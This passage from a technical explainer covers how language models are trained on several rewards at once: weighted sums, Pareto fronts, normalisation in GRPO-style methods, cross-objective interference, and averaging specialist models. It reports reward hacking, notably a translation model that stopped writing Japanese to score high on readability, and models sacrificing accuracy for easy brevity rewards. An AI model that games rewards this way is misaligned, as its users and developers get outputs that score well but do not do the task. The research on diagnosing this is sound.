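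5. An option in a dent can still belong to the Pareto front. Although a point on the joining line beats it on the chart, neither of the two options at the ends has to beat it on both objectives.

Some options on the front can therefore be out of reach for every choice of preference weights. In the driver example, the line joining silence to disclosure passes through (0.5, 0.5), just beyond the referral that works poorly. At equal preference weights, the supporting line lies along this joining line and touches both extremes, but if we tilt it either way, it touches only one. The referral that works well lies beyond the joining line, so supporting lines with many different slopes touch it.

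With three or more objectives, flat planes replace the lines. Lu and colleagues make this version of the argument for language models and respond by adjusting the reward during training. In one of their methods, the developer's preference weights stay fixed, but the total reward grows when the latest version of the model extends the front found so far. On mathematics problems, with a standard training algorithm and half of the preference weight on accuracy, this method raised average accuracy from 83.2 to 85.0 per cent and cut average length from 701 tokens to 619. With equal preference weights, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 82.5 per cent. A better training signal could also explain the gains by helping the model learn faster, and Lu and colleagues report that some objectives stop improving much earlier than others. The gains therefore don't establish that the ordinary method had been missing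 options in dents in the front.

### Filling the dents with random choice

The argument assumes that the available outcomes are separate points. A policy can also choose between options at random, and its average outcome can then lie anywhere on the line between them. A model that writes the headline summary half the time and the tight paragraph half the time averages 4 on completeness and 8.5 on brevity. The two-sentence summary scores 4 and 8, so the mixture matches it on completeness and beats it on brevity. If we count every such mixture as available, the outcomes form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. A convex set has no dents, so every point on its edge has a supporting line through it.

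For a single choice of response, the set of average outcomes is easily shown to be convex, because a policy is already a set of probabilities. The proof is harder for tasks with many steps, because choosing at random at each step is different from picking one policy at the start and sticking to it. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set is convex for these tasks too, although researchers had long believed that step-by-step randomness could make its shape irregular. They concluded that when algorithms fail to find good policies, the weighted sum is not the cause. Qiu and colleagues showed that the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. They also showed that when every preference weight is positive, the policies that are best for some choice of weights are exactly the Pareto optimal ones. Allowing weights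 of zero adds the weakly Pareto optimal policies, for which no alternative improves every objective at once.

This is a strong result, but the poorly working referral remains unreachable. Once coin flips are allowed, the referral is no longer on the front, because a fair coin flip between silence and disclosure has better averages. A method therefore loses nothing by skipping it. Whether that is reassuring depends on three assumptions.

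The most basic assumption is that the model may randomise. If policies must be deterministic, always giving the same response in the same situation, Qiu and colleagues show that a weighted sum can miss Pareto optimal policies. In practice, developers can remove the randomness by running a model so that it always picks its most probable next word. A model trained to give two extreme responses with equal probability will then give whichever is slightly more probable.

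The proofs also guarantee only that suitable preference weights exist, and finding them can be close to impossible. Without a closeness penalty, almost every choice of preference weights leads to a corner of the polytope. A developer can reach a flat side only with preference weights that match its slope exactly. Even then, every policy along that side has the same weighted sum, so the weights don't determine which one is chosen. Qiu and colleagues give the example of two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every way of randomising between them is Pareto optimal, but with equal preference weights they all tie, and with any other preference weights a single action is best. Silence and disclosure tie in the same way.

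Lu, Herman and Yu solve this by adding a bonus for randomness, which bends the flat sides into curves. Each choice of preference weights then has one best outcome, which moves smoothly along the front as the weights change instead of jumping from corner to corner. The closeness penalty has the same effect in language models, which is why the driver formula gave 48 per cent each instead of a tie. In tests on simulated robots, the bonus made training steadier and faster. When the bonus was too strong, performance on a hopping robot got worse, which resembles the drawback of a large β.

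The third assumption, that only averages matter, fails for the driver, who gains nothing from how other cases turn out. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) points out that randomising medical treatment leaves part of the decision to a random-number generator, which may be hard to explain to practitioners. It would be equally hard to explain to a driver that the assistant exposed them because a random number came up above 0.5. If the company judges every conversation separately, convexity gives no reason to drop the poorly working referral. To choose it, the company would need a rule that scores each reply by something other than a weighted sum.

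The randomisation reply holds for a reader who gets hundreds of summaries a week and doesn't mind a mix of short and long ones. On average, that reader loses nothing if maximising a weighted sum never produces the two-sentence summary.

### Equal preference weights and unequal influence

A preference weight only has a clear meaning if the rewards are on comparable scales. Suppose the developer scores disclosure from 0 to 1 as before but scores confidentiality from 0 to 5. At equal preference weights, silence has a mixed reward of 2.5 and disclosure still has 0.5. With β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, silence becomes almost 500 million times as likely as disclosure. Rescaling has the same effect as keeping the original scale, giving confidentiality a preference weight of five sixths and cutting β to a third of its value. To restore the balance between silence and disclosure on the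 new scale, the developer would have to give confidentiality a preference weight of one sixth. Adding a constant to every confidentiality score would not change the probabilities.

Reward models make this harder to notice because nobody chooses their scale directly. The gaps between their scores reflect how predictable people's choices are, so an objective people agree on tends to produce wide gaps. That objective can then dominate the sum even if the developer considers it no more important than the others.

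The spread of a reward also matters inside the training algorithm. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several responses to each prompt. The program adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of those totals, a measure of their spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. *DVAO* (2026) describes adding the rewards before normalising them in this way as the usual approach to handling several objectives.

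Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that, when rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. They simulated two rewards with the same average and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The advantage follows the reward with the wider spread almost exactly, even though the two have equal preference weights.

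They fix this by normalising each reward separately before adding. For each reward, they subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation, so that all rewards have the same spread. In the example, both correlations become 0.71.

The difference was clear when they trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its outputs was a simple English paraphrase that scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent when the rewards were normalised separately.

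Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identified another problem with adding rewards before normalising them. Suppose a model writes two responses, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one point, GRPO gives them advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response earns both points, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the spread cancels the difference. Training then rewards meeting one objective as strongly as meeting both. GDPO, developed at Nvidia, normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by the preference weights and adds them. The response with one point still gets 0.71, but the one with both gets 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts.

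In five training runs on a tool-calling task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. Its formatting was correct 81 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76 per cent with GRPO. When Liu and colleagues instead just left out the division by the standard deviation, the formatting was correct 0 per cent of the time.

Separate normalisation removes information about how much is at stake. Suppose the model writes three replies that score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 on confidentiality and 0, 0.5 and 1 on disclosure. The last reply is nearly perfect on both duties and has by far the highest sum before normalisation. After normalisation, the confidentiality scores become 1.22, 0 and −1.22 and the disclosure scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. At equal preference weights, all three replies total zero, so the model learns nothing from them. A loss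 of 0.02 on confidentiality has cancelled out a gain of 1 on disclosure. Normalising makes sense when the scales are arbitrary, as with most reward models, but if the developer chose the scales to reflect real stakes, normalising discards them.

Even when rewards are on a comparable scale, changing their weights can have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the first two reductions changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, with either GRPO or GDPO, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't consistently increase it. Overlong answers became clearly more common only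 at 0.25. Liu and colleagues argue that training still favours the length reward at half the weight because keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. Changing the weight had more predictable effects once they gave the length reward only for correct answers.

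## How training on a weighted sum can make one objective worse

An objective that is easy to learn, such as giving short answers, can dominate the mixed reward. It can also lower the score on a harder objective, such as giving correct answers, while the mixed reward keeps rising. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference. They say an objective suffers interference if its score falls from its peak by more than the usual noise between steps and by more than 15 per cent of the range it covered in training, while at least one other objective improves after that peak.

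They chose 15 per cent because it fell in a gap in their own results. Models trained only on accuracy lost at most 11 per cent of the range, and models trained on three objectives lost between 23 and 45 per cent.

### The covariance law

The formula for the best policy describes where training should end up. Lu and Jiang apply the same formula to one small step of training, with the current model in place of the reference model and a small step size η in place of 1/β:

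new probability = old probability × e^(η × mixed reward) ÷ total

The effect on a single objective follows in four steps.

1. When x is small, e^x is about 1 + x. The step therefore multiplies each response's probability by about 1 + η × mixed reward, before rescaling.
2. The total is about 1 + η × average mixed reward. Dividing by it leaves a multiplier of about 1 + η × (mixed reward − average mixed reward), so responses with an above-average mixed reward become more likely and the rest become less likely.
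3. An objective's average score is the sum, over all responses, of probability times reward. Putting in the new probabilities and subtracting the old average leaves η × the average of reward × (mixed reward − average mixed reward).
4. That last average is the covariance between the objective's reward and the mixed reward. It is positive if responses that score well on one tend to score well on the other, and negative if they tend to score badly.

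The result is the covariance law:

change in an objective's average score ≈ η × covariance(its reward, mixed reward)

The covariance is computed over the model's own responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts, so its sign can change as the model changes. With a weighted sum, it splits into one term for each objective. The objective's own term, its preference weight times the variance of its reward, is never negative. An objective therefore falls only if it is negatively correlated with other objectives and their terms outweigh its own.

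### An example with two responses

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a model that has only two responses. As an example with invented numbers, suppose such a model answers a mathematics problem with either a long, rambling solution that is correct or a short, neatly numbered one that is wrong. The long solution scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for conciseness and clarity, and the short one scores the reverse. With equal preference weights, the mixed reward is one third for the long solution and two thirds for the short one.

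The model starts by giving the short solution 20 per cent of the time. With two responses, the covariance is the product of their probabilities, the gap in accuracy and the gap in mixed reward:

0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − 0) × (1/3 − 2/3) ≈ −0.053

With a step size of 0.3, the law predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.016 in the first step, and the exact formula gives a fall of 0.0165. Repeating the step gives the following figures.

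| Steps | Probability of the short solution | Average accuracy | Average mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 65% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 83% | 0.17 | 0.61 |

A developer who watched only the mixed reward would think training was going well. If accuracy had a preference weight above one half, the result would reverse, because the long solution would then have the higher mixed reward.

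### What happened in real training

Lu and Jiang compared nine existing ways of combining objectives with their own method, COVER. Some of the nine combine rewards, as fixed preference weights do, while others combine gradients, the directions in which each objective would push the model's parameters. They ran all ten methods on three small models, using competition problems from the MATH-500 dataset with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that got worse. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family were used in 18 of those 19 runs. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only fixed equal preference weights caused interference.

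Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one objective, so they also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone. The table shows the results at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Rewards used | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
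| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal preference weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak when it was the only objective and by 0.141 when the model was also trained on the other two, so most of the larger drop came from combining the objectives. The model from the mixed run was still far more accurate than the untrained model, which had an accuracy of 0.020. The instruction-tuned version of the same model started at 0.48 and ended lower, at 0.38 to 0.46, under every method but one.

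The design of the rewards probably explains part of this. A response earns the clarity reward if it gives an answer in the required format and contains either two numbered items or two words such as "first" and "then". It earns the conciseness reward if it is shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the threshold falls as the model's responses get shorter. The conciseness reward makes no exception for hard problems that need more working.

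The same thing happened in other tasks. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, Lu and Jiang rewarded conciseness, coverage (how much of a human-written summary the model reproduced) and faithfulness (how much of the model's summary also appeared in the human one). Coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. Faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794, because a summary of a few words can include little that the human one lacks. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, helpfulness fell by 0.04 while instruction-following gained 0.19. The helpfulness reward on IFEval was just a word count, capped at 150 words, so it opposed conciseness by design.

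There was no interference on GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, or on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. We can learn very little from the safety result, because the harmlessness classifier measured toxic language and gave the model 0.999 before training began. The experiments therefore don't show how often helpfulness and harmlessness interfere.

Two larger models had the same problem. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics fell from 0.67 to 0.51 and Ministral-8B's fell from 0.74 to 0.51, while their answers shrank to about 100 tokens. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500, however, rose from 0.31 to 0.80 as its answers shortened from about 1,900 tokens to about 650.

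### Falls that the law does not predict

The covariance law flagged the decline in helpfulness on IFEval. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the mixed reward on 42 per cent of training prompts, far more than the other objectives. But the law missed the larger declines. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.50 to 0.36, although its covariance was negative on almost no prompts. Coverage on XSum collapsed, although its covariance was negative on only 2 per cent of prompts. In both cases the average covariance was positive, so the law predicted a rise.

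Lu and Jiang explain that the law is local, meaning it covers only a single update. That can't be the whole explanation, because a training run is a series of single updates, and an objective that rose at each one would not fall overall. Some assumption behind the law must fail in practice. It may be the assumption that training can adjust the probability of each response separately. In a real network, an update that favours shorter answers to one problem may also shorten answers to others, including those that need more working. The updates may also be too large for the approximation to hold, or an average over the whole run may hide periods when the covariance was negative.

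An objective can also improve despite a negative average covariance. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness rose from 0.39 to 0.72 even though its average covariance was very slightly negative. A developer can treat a negative covariance as a warning, but a positive one doesn't guarantee that the objective won't get worse.

### Why some models suffer more than others

The law also can't explain why Qwen3 models mostly improved on every objective under a procedure that damaged Qwen2.5 models. For this, Lu and Jiang turn to the shape of the mixed reward as a function of the model's parameters. They use a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out places where training stalls far from the best result. Their argument rests on a bound of this form:

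steepness of the mixed reward ≥ μ × (best possible mixed reward − current mixed reward)

If μ is well above zero, the slope can become gentle only near the best result. If μ is close to zero or negative, the bound doesn't rule out a gentle slope elsewhere, and training may stall at a model that satisfies only the easy objectives. Lu and Jiang calculate that μ is larger when the model already gives the best response often, when that response has a high mixed reward, and when the updates from its individual tokens reinforce each other.

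This would fit the results if Qwen3 models were already more likely to write short, correct solutions before training. But Lu and Jiang did not measure μ for any of the models, because the calculation takes too much compute. A training method they based on the idea brought no gains. Even a favourable μ would help only the mixed reward, which can rise while one of its objectives falls. Their explanation of the difference between the two families is therefore plausible but untested.

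### COVER

COVER, short for covariance-floor enforced reweighting, changes the preference weights during training. For each objective, it keeps a running average of the covariance between the objective's reward and a measure of how strongly the current update favours each response. When that average drops below a chosen target, COVER raises the objective's weight relative to the others. It never lowers a weight directly, and it leaves the relative weights unchanged when all objectives are above their targets.

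On MATH-500 with the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an accuracy target of 0.40 raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and reduced the drop from peak accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101. Answers grew from 116 to 189 tokens, and conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. COVER had moved the model to a different compromise between the objectives, with accuracy's share of the preference weights rising from 33 to 74 per cent.

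It is unclear how much the covariance signal contributed. Accuracy's covariance normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached targets of 0.20 or above, and with those targets COVER raised the preference weight at every step. A simple schedule of steady increases might have done as well. With a target of 0.15, which is inside the normal range, the average fall over three runs was no smaller than with fixed preference weights. Results on IFEval give some evidence that the timing of weight changes helps. COVER scored 0.714 for instruction following, against 0.676 for a run that held COVER's average preference weights fixed throughout, though that run scored higher on helpfulness.

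COVER works best on slow declines. On the programming problems, it cut the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, again with longer answers. On XSum it made no difference. Coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, when COVER had raised coverage's share of the preference weights to only 35 per cent. The share eventually reached 68 per cent, but coverage still ended at 0.053. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 helped reliably, while higher targets sometimes failed to prevent a collapse in accuracy.

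### Earlier claims for adaptive methods

Several research groups had already proposed replacements for fixed preference weights, and most reported better results on every objective. These methods performed much worse in Lu and Jiang's comparison.

One is dynamic reward weighting, which Lu, Jiang and colleagues developed in an earlier project. Besides the method that rewards a model for extending the front, they proposed one that uses gradients to adjust the preference weights. At each step, it gives more weight to objectives whose gradients are large and point in the same direction as the others'. With Qwen3-8B trained using GRPO, this method matched the best accuracy of any fixed setting, 0.836, with answers of 650 tokens instead of 831.

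Those figures are averages over the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that were on the Pareto front at any point in training, so a decline late in a run hardly lowers them. Lu and Jiang measured performance at the end of each run. On the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, dynamic weighting reached a final accuracy of 0.361, against 0.359 for fixed preference weights. But it avoided interference on Qwen3-1.7B, where fixed weights failed. Lu and colleagues had themselves reported limited gains on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers reduced accuracy.

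A second group of methods looks for an update that improves every objective at once. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. If that average isn't zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective. Suppose two gradients are at right angles, one of length 4 and the other of length 1. MGDA gives the longer one a weight of 1/17 and the shorter one 16/17, so both objectives improve at the same rate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that this holds back objectives that still have a lot to learn, since these tend to have longer gradients. Their method, GAPO, rescales the gradients before averaging them. In this example, the basic form of GAPO would give each rescaled gradient a weight of one half, and the objective with the longer original gradient would improve four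 times as fast as the other.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GAPO scored 7.5 for helpfulness and 7.9 for harmlessness, compared with 7.3 and 5.9 for MGDA. These scores came from the same reward models used in training, but GPT-4o, as a separate judge, also rated GAPO well on both objectives. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using a single model is a limitation, and it is a serious one because interference varies so much between models.

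Lu and Jiang did not run GAPO, but they did run MGDA, and accuracy on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by 42 percentage points, the largest fall of any method. The guarantee that such methods improve every objective assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a limited number of responses. The methods may also have had little conflict to resolve, since Lu and Jiang found that the objectives' gradients were mostly close to right angles during training and seldom pointed in opposing directions.

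*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that avoids computing a separate gradient for each objective. PAMA instead takes each response's advantages on the separate objectives and sets any negative ones to zero. The combination of advantages with the smallest size then has a simple formula. For a single response, it is the smallest advantage, so the response gets no reinforcement unless it is better than expected on every objective. He and Maghsudi prove that, under certain assumptions, PAMA converges to a point where no small change improves all objectives at once. This guarantee is weak because a poor model can also be at such a point.

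In their experiments, PAMA beat fixed preference weights on three models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. One reward was always for longer text, and the other was for positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. PAMA has done badly with other rewards. Lu and colleagues wrote their own version for Qwen3-8B and got an accuracy of 0.36, compared with 0.83 for equal fixed preference weights. In Lu and Jiang's comparison, PAMA failed to learn the mathematics task on two of the three small models and barely changed the third. This may be because a model that rarely writes a correct, clear and concise answer gives PAMA little to reinforce.

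### Real conflicts and conflicts along the way

Two objectives truly conflict if no response the model could give serves both well. They conflict only along the path of training if a response that serves both exists, but training first favours responses that sacrifice one objective. The covariance law can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the responses the model gives now.

Suppose the model in the mathematics example can also write a third response, a short, clear and correct solution that scores 1 on all three objectives, but does so only once in a thousand responses. With the same step size and equal preference weights, accuracy again falls, from 0.80 to about 0.22 after 35 steps, because the short wrong solution is common enough to gain probability first. The short correct solution then displaces it, and accuracy rises to 0.43 after 50 steps and 0.94 after 80. A developer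 who stopped at step 35 would wrongly conclude that accuracy and brevity were incompatible.

The formula assumes that every response contributes to each update. Real training reinforces only the responses that the model writes, so it may never reinforce one that appears once in a thousand attempts. The convexity proofs concern the best policy for given preference weights and don't show whether training will reach it.

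The results on Qwen3-1.7B look like a conflict along the path. With fixed preference weights, accuracy fell 20 points from its peak. With COVER, it fell only 4 points and finished at 0.65, the highest of any method. The four-token summaries are closer to a true conflict, because no summary that short can cover a news article. Developers can respond to a conflict along the path by changing the preference weights during training, or by first teaching the model to give the rare good response. Neither will help the driver's assistant if the company has no doctor and no other reply protects both the driver and the public.

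## Averaging the parameters of separately trained models

With parameter averaging, each model trains on a single reward, so an easy objective can't interfere with learning a harder one. The developer combines the objectives only afterwards, by averaging the finished models' parameters. The resulting model has not itself been trained, and whether it behaves sensibly depends largely on how far apart the original models' parameters have moved.

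### Making a rewarded soup

Rewarded soups take their name from "model soups", which are averages of models trained on the same objective with different settings. Rame and colleagues make a rewarded soup in three stages.

1. Start from one pre-trained model that already follows instructions. Make a copy for each objective and train each copy on that objective's reward alone. These copies are the specialists.
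2. Give each specialist a share between 0 and 1, with the shares adding up to 1. For every parameter, multiply each specialist's value by its share and add the results. If a parameter is 0.30 in one specialist and 0.50 in the other, shares of 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.35. Try several sets of shares on sample prompts and keep the set that best suits the user.
3. Run the averaged model like any other. It is the same size as one specialist, so it costs no more to run.

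Two objectives need only two training runs, while reward mixing would need eleven runs for eleven settings of the dial.

The method rests on two working hypotheses. The first is that, for every objective,

reward of the averaged model ≥ sum of (share × reward of each specialist)

Under the hypothesis, if two specialists score 0.9 and 0.5 for completeness, an equal average of them must score at least 0.7. A program that switched between the two specialists at random would also average 0.7, so the hypothesis means that a soup is never worse than random switching on any objective. A soup that merely chose at random between silence and disclosure would still satisfy it.

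The second hypothesis is that the averaged models trace the whole Pareto front as the shares change. If so, for any user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards, some soup is the best available model. Nobody knows the true front for a large model, so Rame and colleagues compared the soups with models trained on mixed rewards, keeping everything else in training the same.

### Why averaging can work in a non-linear network

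A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the setting halfway between two good ones may be very bad. A model with only two parameters, a and b, can show this. Its score is a × b, as if a signal passed through two layers that each multiplied it by one number.

| First model | Second model | Their scores | Average model | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 2) | (2, 2.2) | 4.4 and 4.4 | (2.1, 2.1) | 4.41 |
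| (2, 2) | (−2, −2) | 4 and 4 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The models in the first row both started at (2, 2) and made small moves, and their average works as well as they do. The models in the second row do the same job as each other, because two minus signs cancel, but their average does nothing. A little algebra gives the general rule:

score of the average = average of the scores − (difference in a × difference in b) / 4

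In the first row, the differences are 0.2 and −0.2, so the correction adds 0.01. In the second row, both differences are 4, and the correction reduces the score to zero. Moving two models ten times as far apart makes the correction a hundred times as large.

Something similar holds for full-sized networks. Rame and colleagues show that when two models have similar parameters, averaging those parameters gives almost the same output as running both models and averaging their outputs. The error grows with the square of the distance between the two sets of parameters. In their image captioning tests, averaging the outputs worked better but took twice as much compute to run.

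Two trained networks have *linear mode connectivity* when performance holds up all the way along the straight line between their parameters. The main condition is a shared pre-trained starting point, which keeps the specialists close together. Networks trained from scratch lack this connection. They can store the same feature in different neurons, and attempts to match the neurons before averaging had achieved only moderate results by 2023. Averaging still worked when Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps on two tasks, although longer training might be expected to drive the specialists apart.

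The cancelling minus signs have a counterpart in real language models. An attention layer, which lets a model relate one word to others, multiplies two sets of numbers called queries and keys. Reversing the sign of the parameters behind both leaves their product unchanged. Shi and colleagues did this in the last two layers of a model trained for relevance, then averaged it with one trained for factuality. The averaged models were noticeably worse than those made with the unaltered relevance model, even though the altered one behaved exactly as before. Ordinary training from a shared start is unlikely to reverse all those signs together, so developers probably won't meet this fault. But the test shows that averaging good specialists can give poor results if their parameters are incompatible.

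### The argument from quadratic rewards

Rame and colleagues also prove that soups come close to the best possible model under a simplifying assumption. They assume that each reward is highest at its own specialist's parameters and falls with the square of the distance from them, though it may fall faster in some directions than in others. Most smooth functions look like this near a peak.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y:

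reward 1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

reward 2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first specialist is at (1, 1) and the second is at (3, −1). Suppose the user gives the two rewards equal preference weights.

1. Find the best value of each parameter separately. The rewards are equally steep in x, so the best x is halfway between the specialists, at 2. Reward 2 is four times as steep in y, so the best y is four fifths of the way to the second specialist, at −0.6. The best model is therefore (2, −0.6), with a mixed reward of −2.6.
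2. A soup applies one share to every parameter. Here x calls for a share of 0.5 for the second specialist and y calls for 0.8, so no soup can satisfy both. If the ratio between the two steepnesses were the same in every direction, all parameters would call for the same share and a soup would reach the best model.
3. When the ratios differ, the best soup uses a compromise share. In this example it is about 0.71, which gives a mixed reward of −2.86.
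4. The loss depends on how much the parameters disagree about the share. The proof limits this disagreement using the largest ratio between the two steepnesses in any direction.

A soup with equal shares is at (2, 0) and scores −3.5. About 70 per cent of its shortfall comes from assuming that equal preference weights call for equal shares, and testing several shares would recover that part. The rest is unavoidable with a single share.

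To judge the size of the unavoidable loss, suppose each specialist scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the other. With equal preference weights, the best soup scores 0.75. The best possible model scores at most 0.78 if the largest ratio is 2, and at most 0.92 if it is 10. As the ratio grows, this limit approaches 1 and the guarantee becomes useless.

Besides quadratic rewards, the proof requires that the special directions of the two rewards line up and that each specialist maximizes its own reward. The quadratic assumption already guarantees a good compromise, because it implies that an equal soup scores 0.75 on both objectives. In the driver example, if the assistant can only keep silent or disclose, its average scores for the two duties add up to 1, so it cannot score 0.75 on both, however close together the specialists are. The quadratic assumption must therefore fail somewhere between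 a silence specialist and a disclosure specialist.

### The original experiments

Rame and colleagues ran their language experiments on LLaMA-7B, a model from early 2023 that is small and weak by current standards. They trained it to follow instructions, then trained specialised versions using low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model. The summarising versions, one trained for completeness and one for factuality, produced single sentences of 16 to 32 tokens.

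Whole fronts were compared by hypervolume, here the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news articles, reward mixing did slightly better, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for the soups. On Reddit posts, the soups did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. Overall, the two methods did about equally well on summaries, and the soups needed far fewer training runs.

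The results on other tasks were more mixed.

| Task | Rewards | Soups compared with reward mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions | BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of word overlap | Equal hypervolume, 0.140 |
| Image captions | METEOR and another overlap measure | Worse |
| Image generation | Two models of aesthetic taste | Better |
| Simulated walking | Speed, with and without a penalty for effort | Slightly worse |

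In the walking task, one specialist earned reward for speed alone and the other lost reward for large movements. Training one policy with half the penalty slightly beat every average of the two specialists. But in image generation, an average that gave the second specialist a weight of only 0.1 or 0.2 beat the first specialist even on the reward the first was trained on. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging also smooths out noise from training, as it does in ordinary model soups.

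They found that soups did best when the rewards were similar. METEOR was the outlier among the captioning measures, since training on it worsened scores on the others. In image generation, results got worse when they added a reward for detecting unsafe images, which was inversely correlated with image quality. They expect soups to do worse when rewards are fully opposed, because the specialists move further apart and the steepness ratios in the proof grow.

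Averaging can also cancel out the gains from training. On a task of locating objects in pictures, a model trained on small objects got worse at large ones. An equal average of three models, one each for small, medium and large objects, performed only as well as the starting model, and mixing the rewards did no better.

None of these rewards represented an all-or-nothing duty, which can't be partly satisfied. A summary can be slightly more complete, a caption can share one more word with a human-written one, and a robot can walk slightly faster. Even the "helpful assistant" experiment averaged specialists trained with four reward models that all judged whether an answer was adequate. The results are good evidence for blending qualities that vary by degree, but they don't show what happens when a model must either keep a secret or reveal it.

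### A case where no average is best

Shi and colleagues proved that the second hypothesis can fail under the usual KL penalty. Their counterexample has three responses and three rewards. Each reward gives 1 point to a different response and 0 to the other two. The reference model gives all three responses the same probability, and β is 1.

The network multiplies the weights of its two layers, like a and b above. Each specialist has a 1 in its own position in both layers and zeros everywhere else, so its own response gets a raw score of 1 × 1 = 1 and the others get 0. The network turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores.

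Averaging the specialists sets each one's position in both layers to its share, so the raw score for its response is that share squared. A specialist with a share of one third adds only one ninth to that score.

Now suppose the preference weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The best policy has raw scores that rise in steps of one third, such as 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Each raw score is the square of a share, so the shares would have to be 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to 1.39. Adding the same amount to all three raw scores would preserve the gaps but require even larger shares. Since shares must add up to 1, no average of the specialists gives the best policy.

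In this example, the soup's reward after the penalty is only about 0.005 below the best policy's. Using the preference weights as shares gives the three responses probabilities of 27, 30 and 42 per cent, while the best policy gives them 23, 32 and 45 per cent. The proof shows that soups have no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that they usually fail badly.

Shi and colleagues also find that if the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters gives exactly the policy that reward mixing is meant to produce. In that case, a soup for the driver's assistant with equal preference weights would reproduce the coin flip between silence and disclosure.

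### Failures in trained models

A test with three objectives gives a better idea of how soups perform in practice. Shi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then averaged their parameters in equal shares. In the table below, the random switching row gives the plain average of the specialists' scores, which is the expected score from picking a specialist at random for each prompt.

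| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| Random switching | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Equal soup | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

The soup beats random switching on helpfulness but does worse on harmlessness and humour, so the first hypothesis fails here. Its average score across the three objectives is 0.39, against 0.41 for random switching and 0.44 for multi-objective decoding, which mixes the specialists' predictions. The soup does better with other preference weights. When helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, its weighted score is 1.27, against 1.06 for random switching with the same odds.

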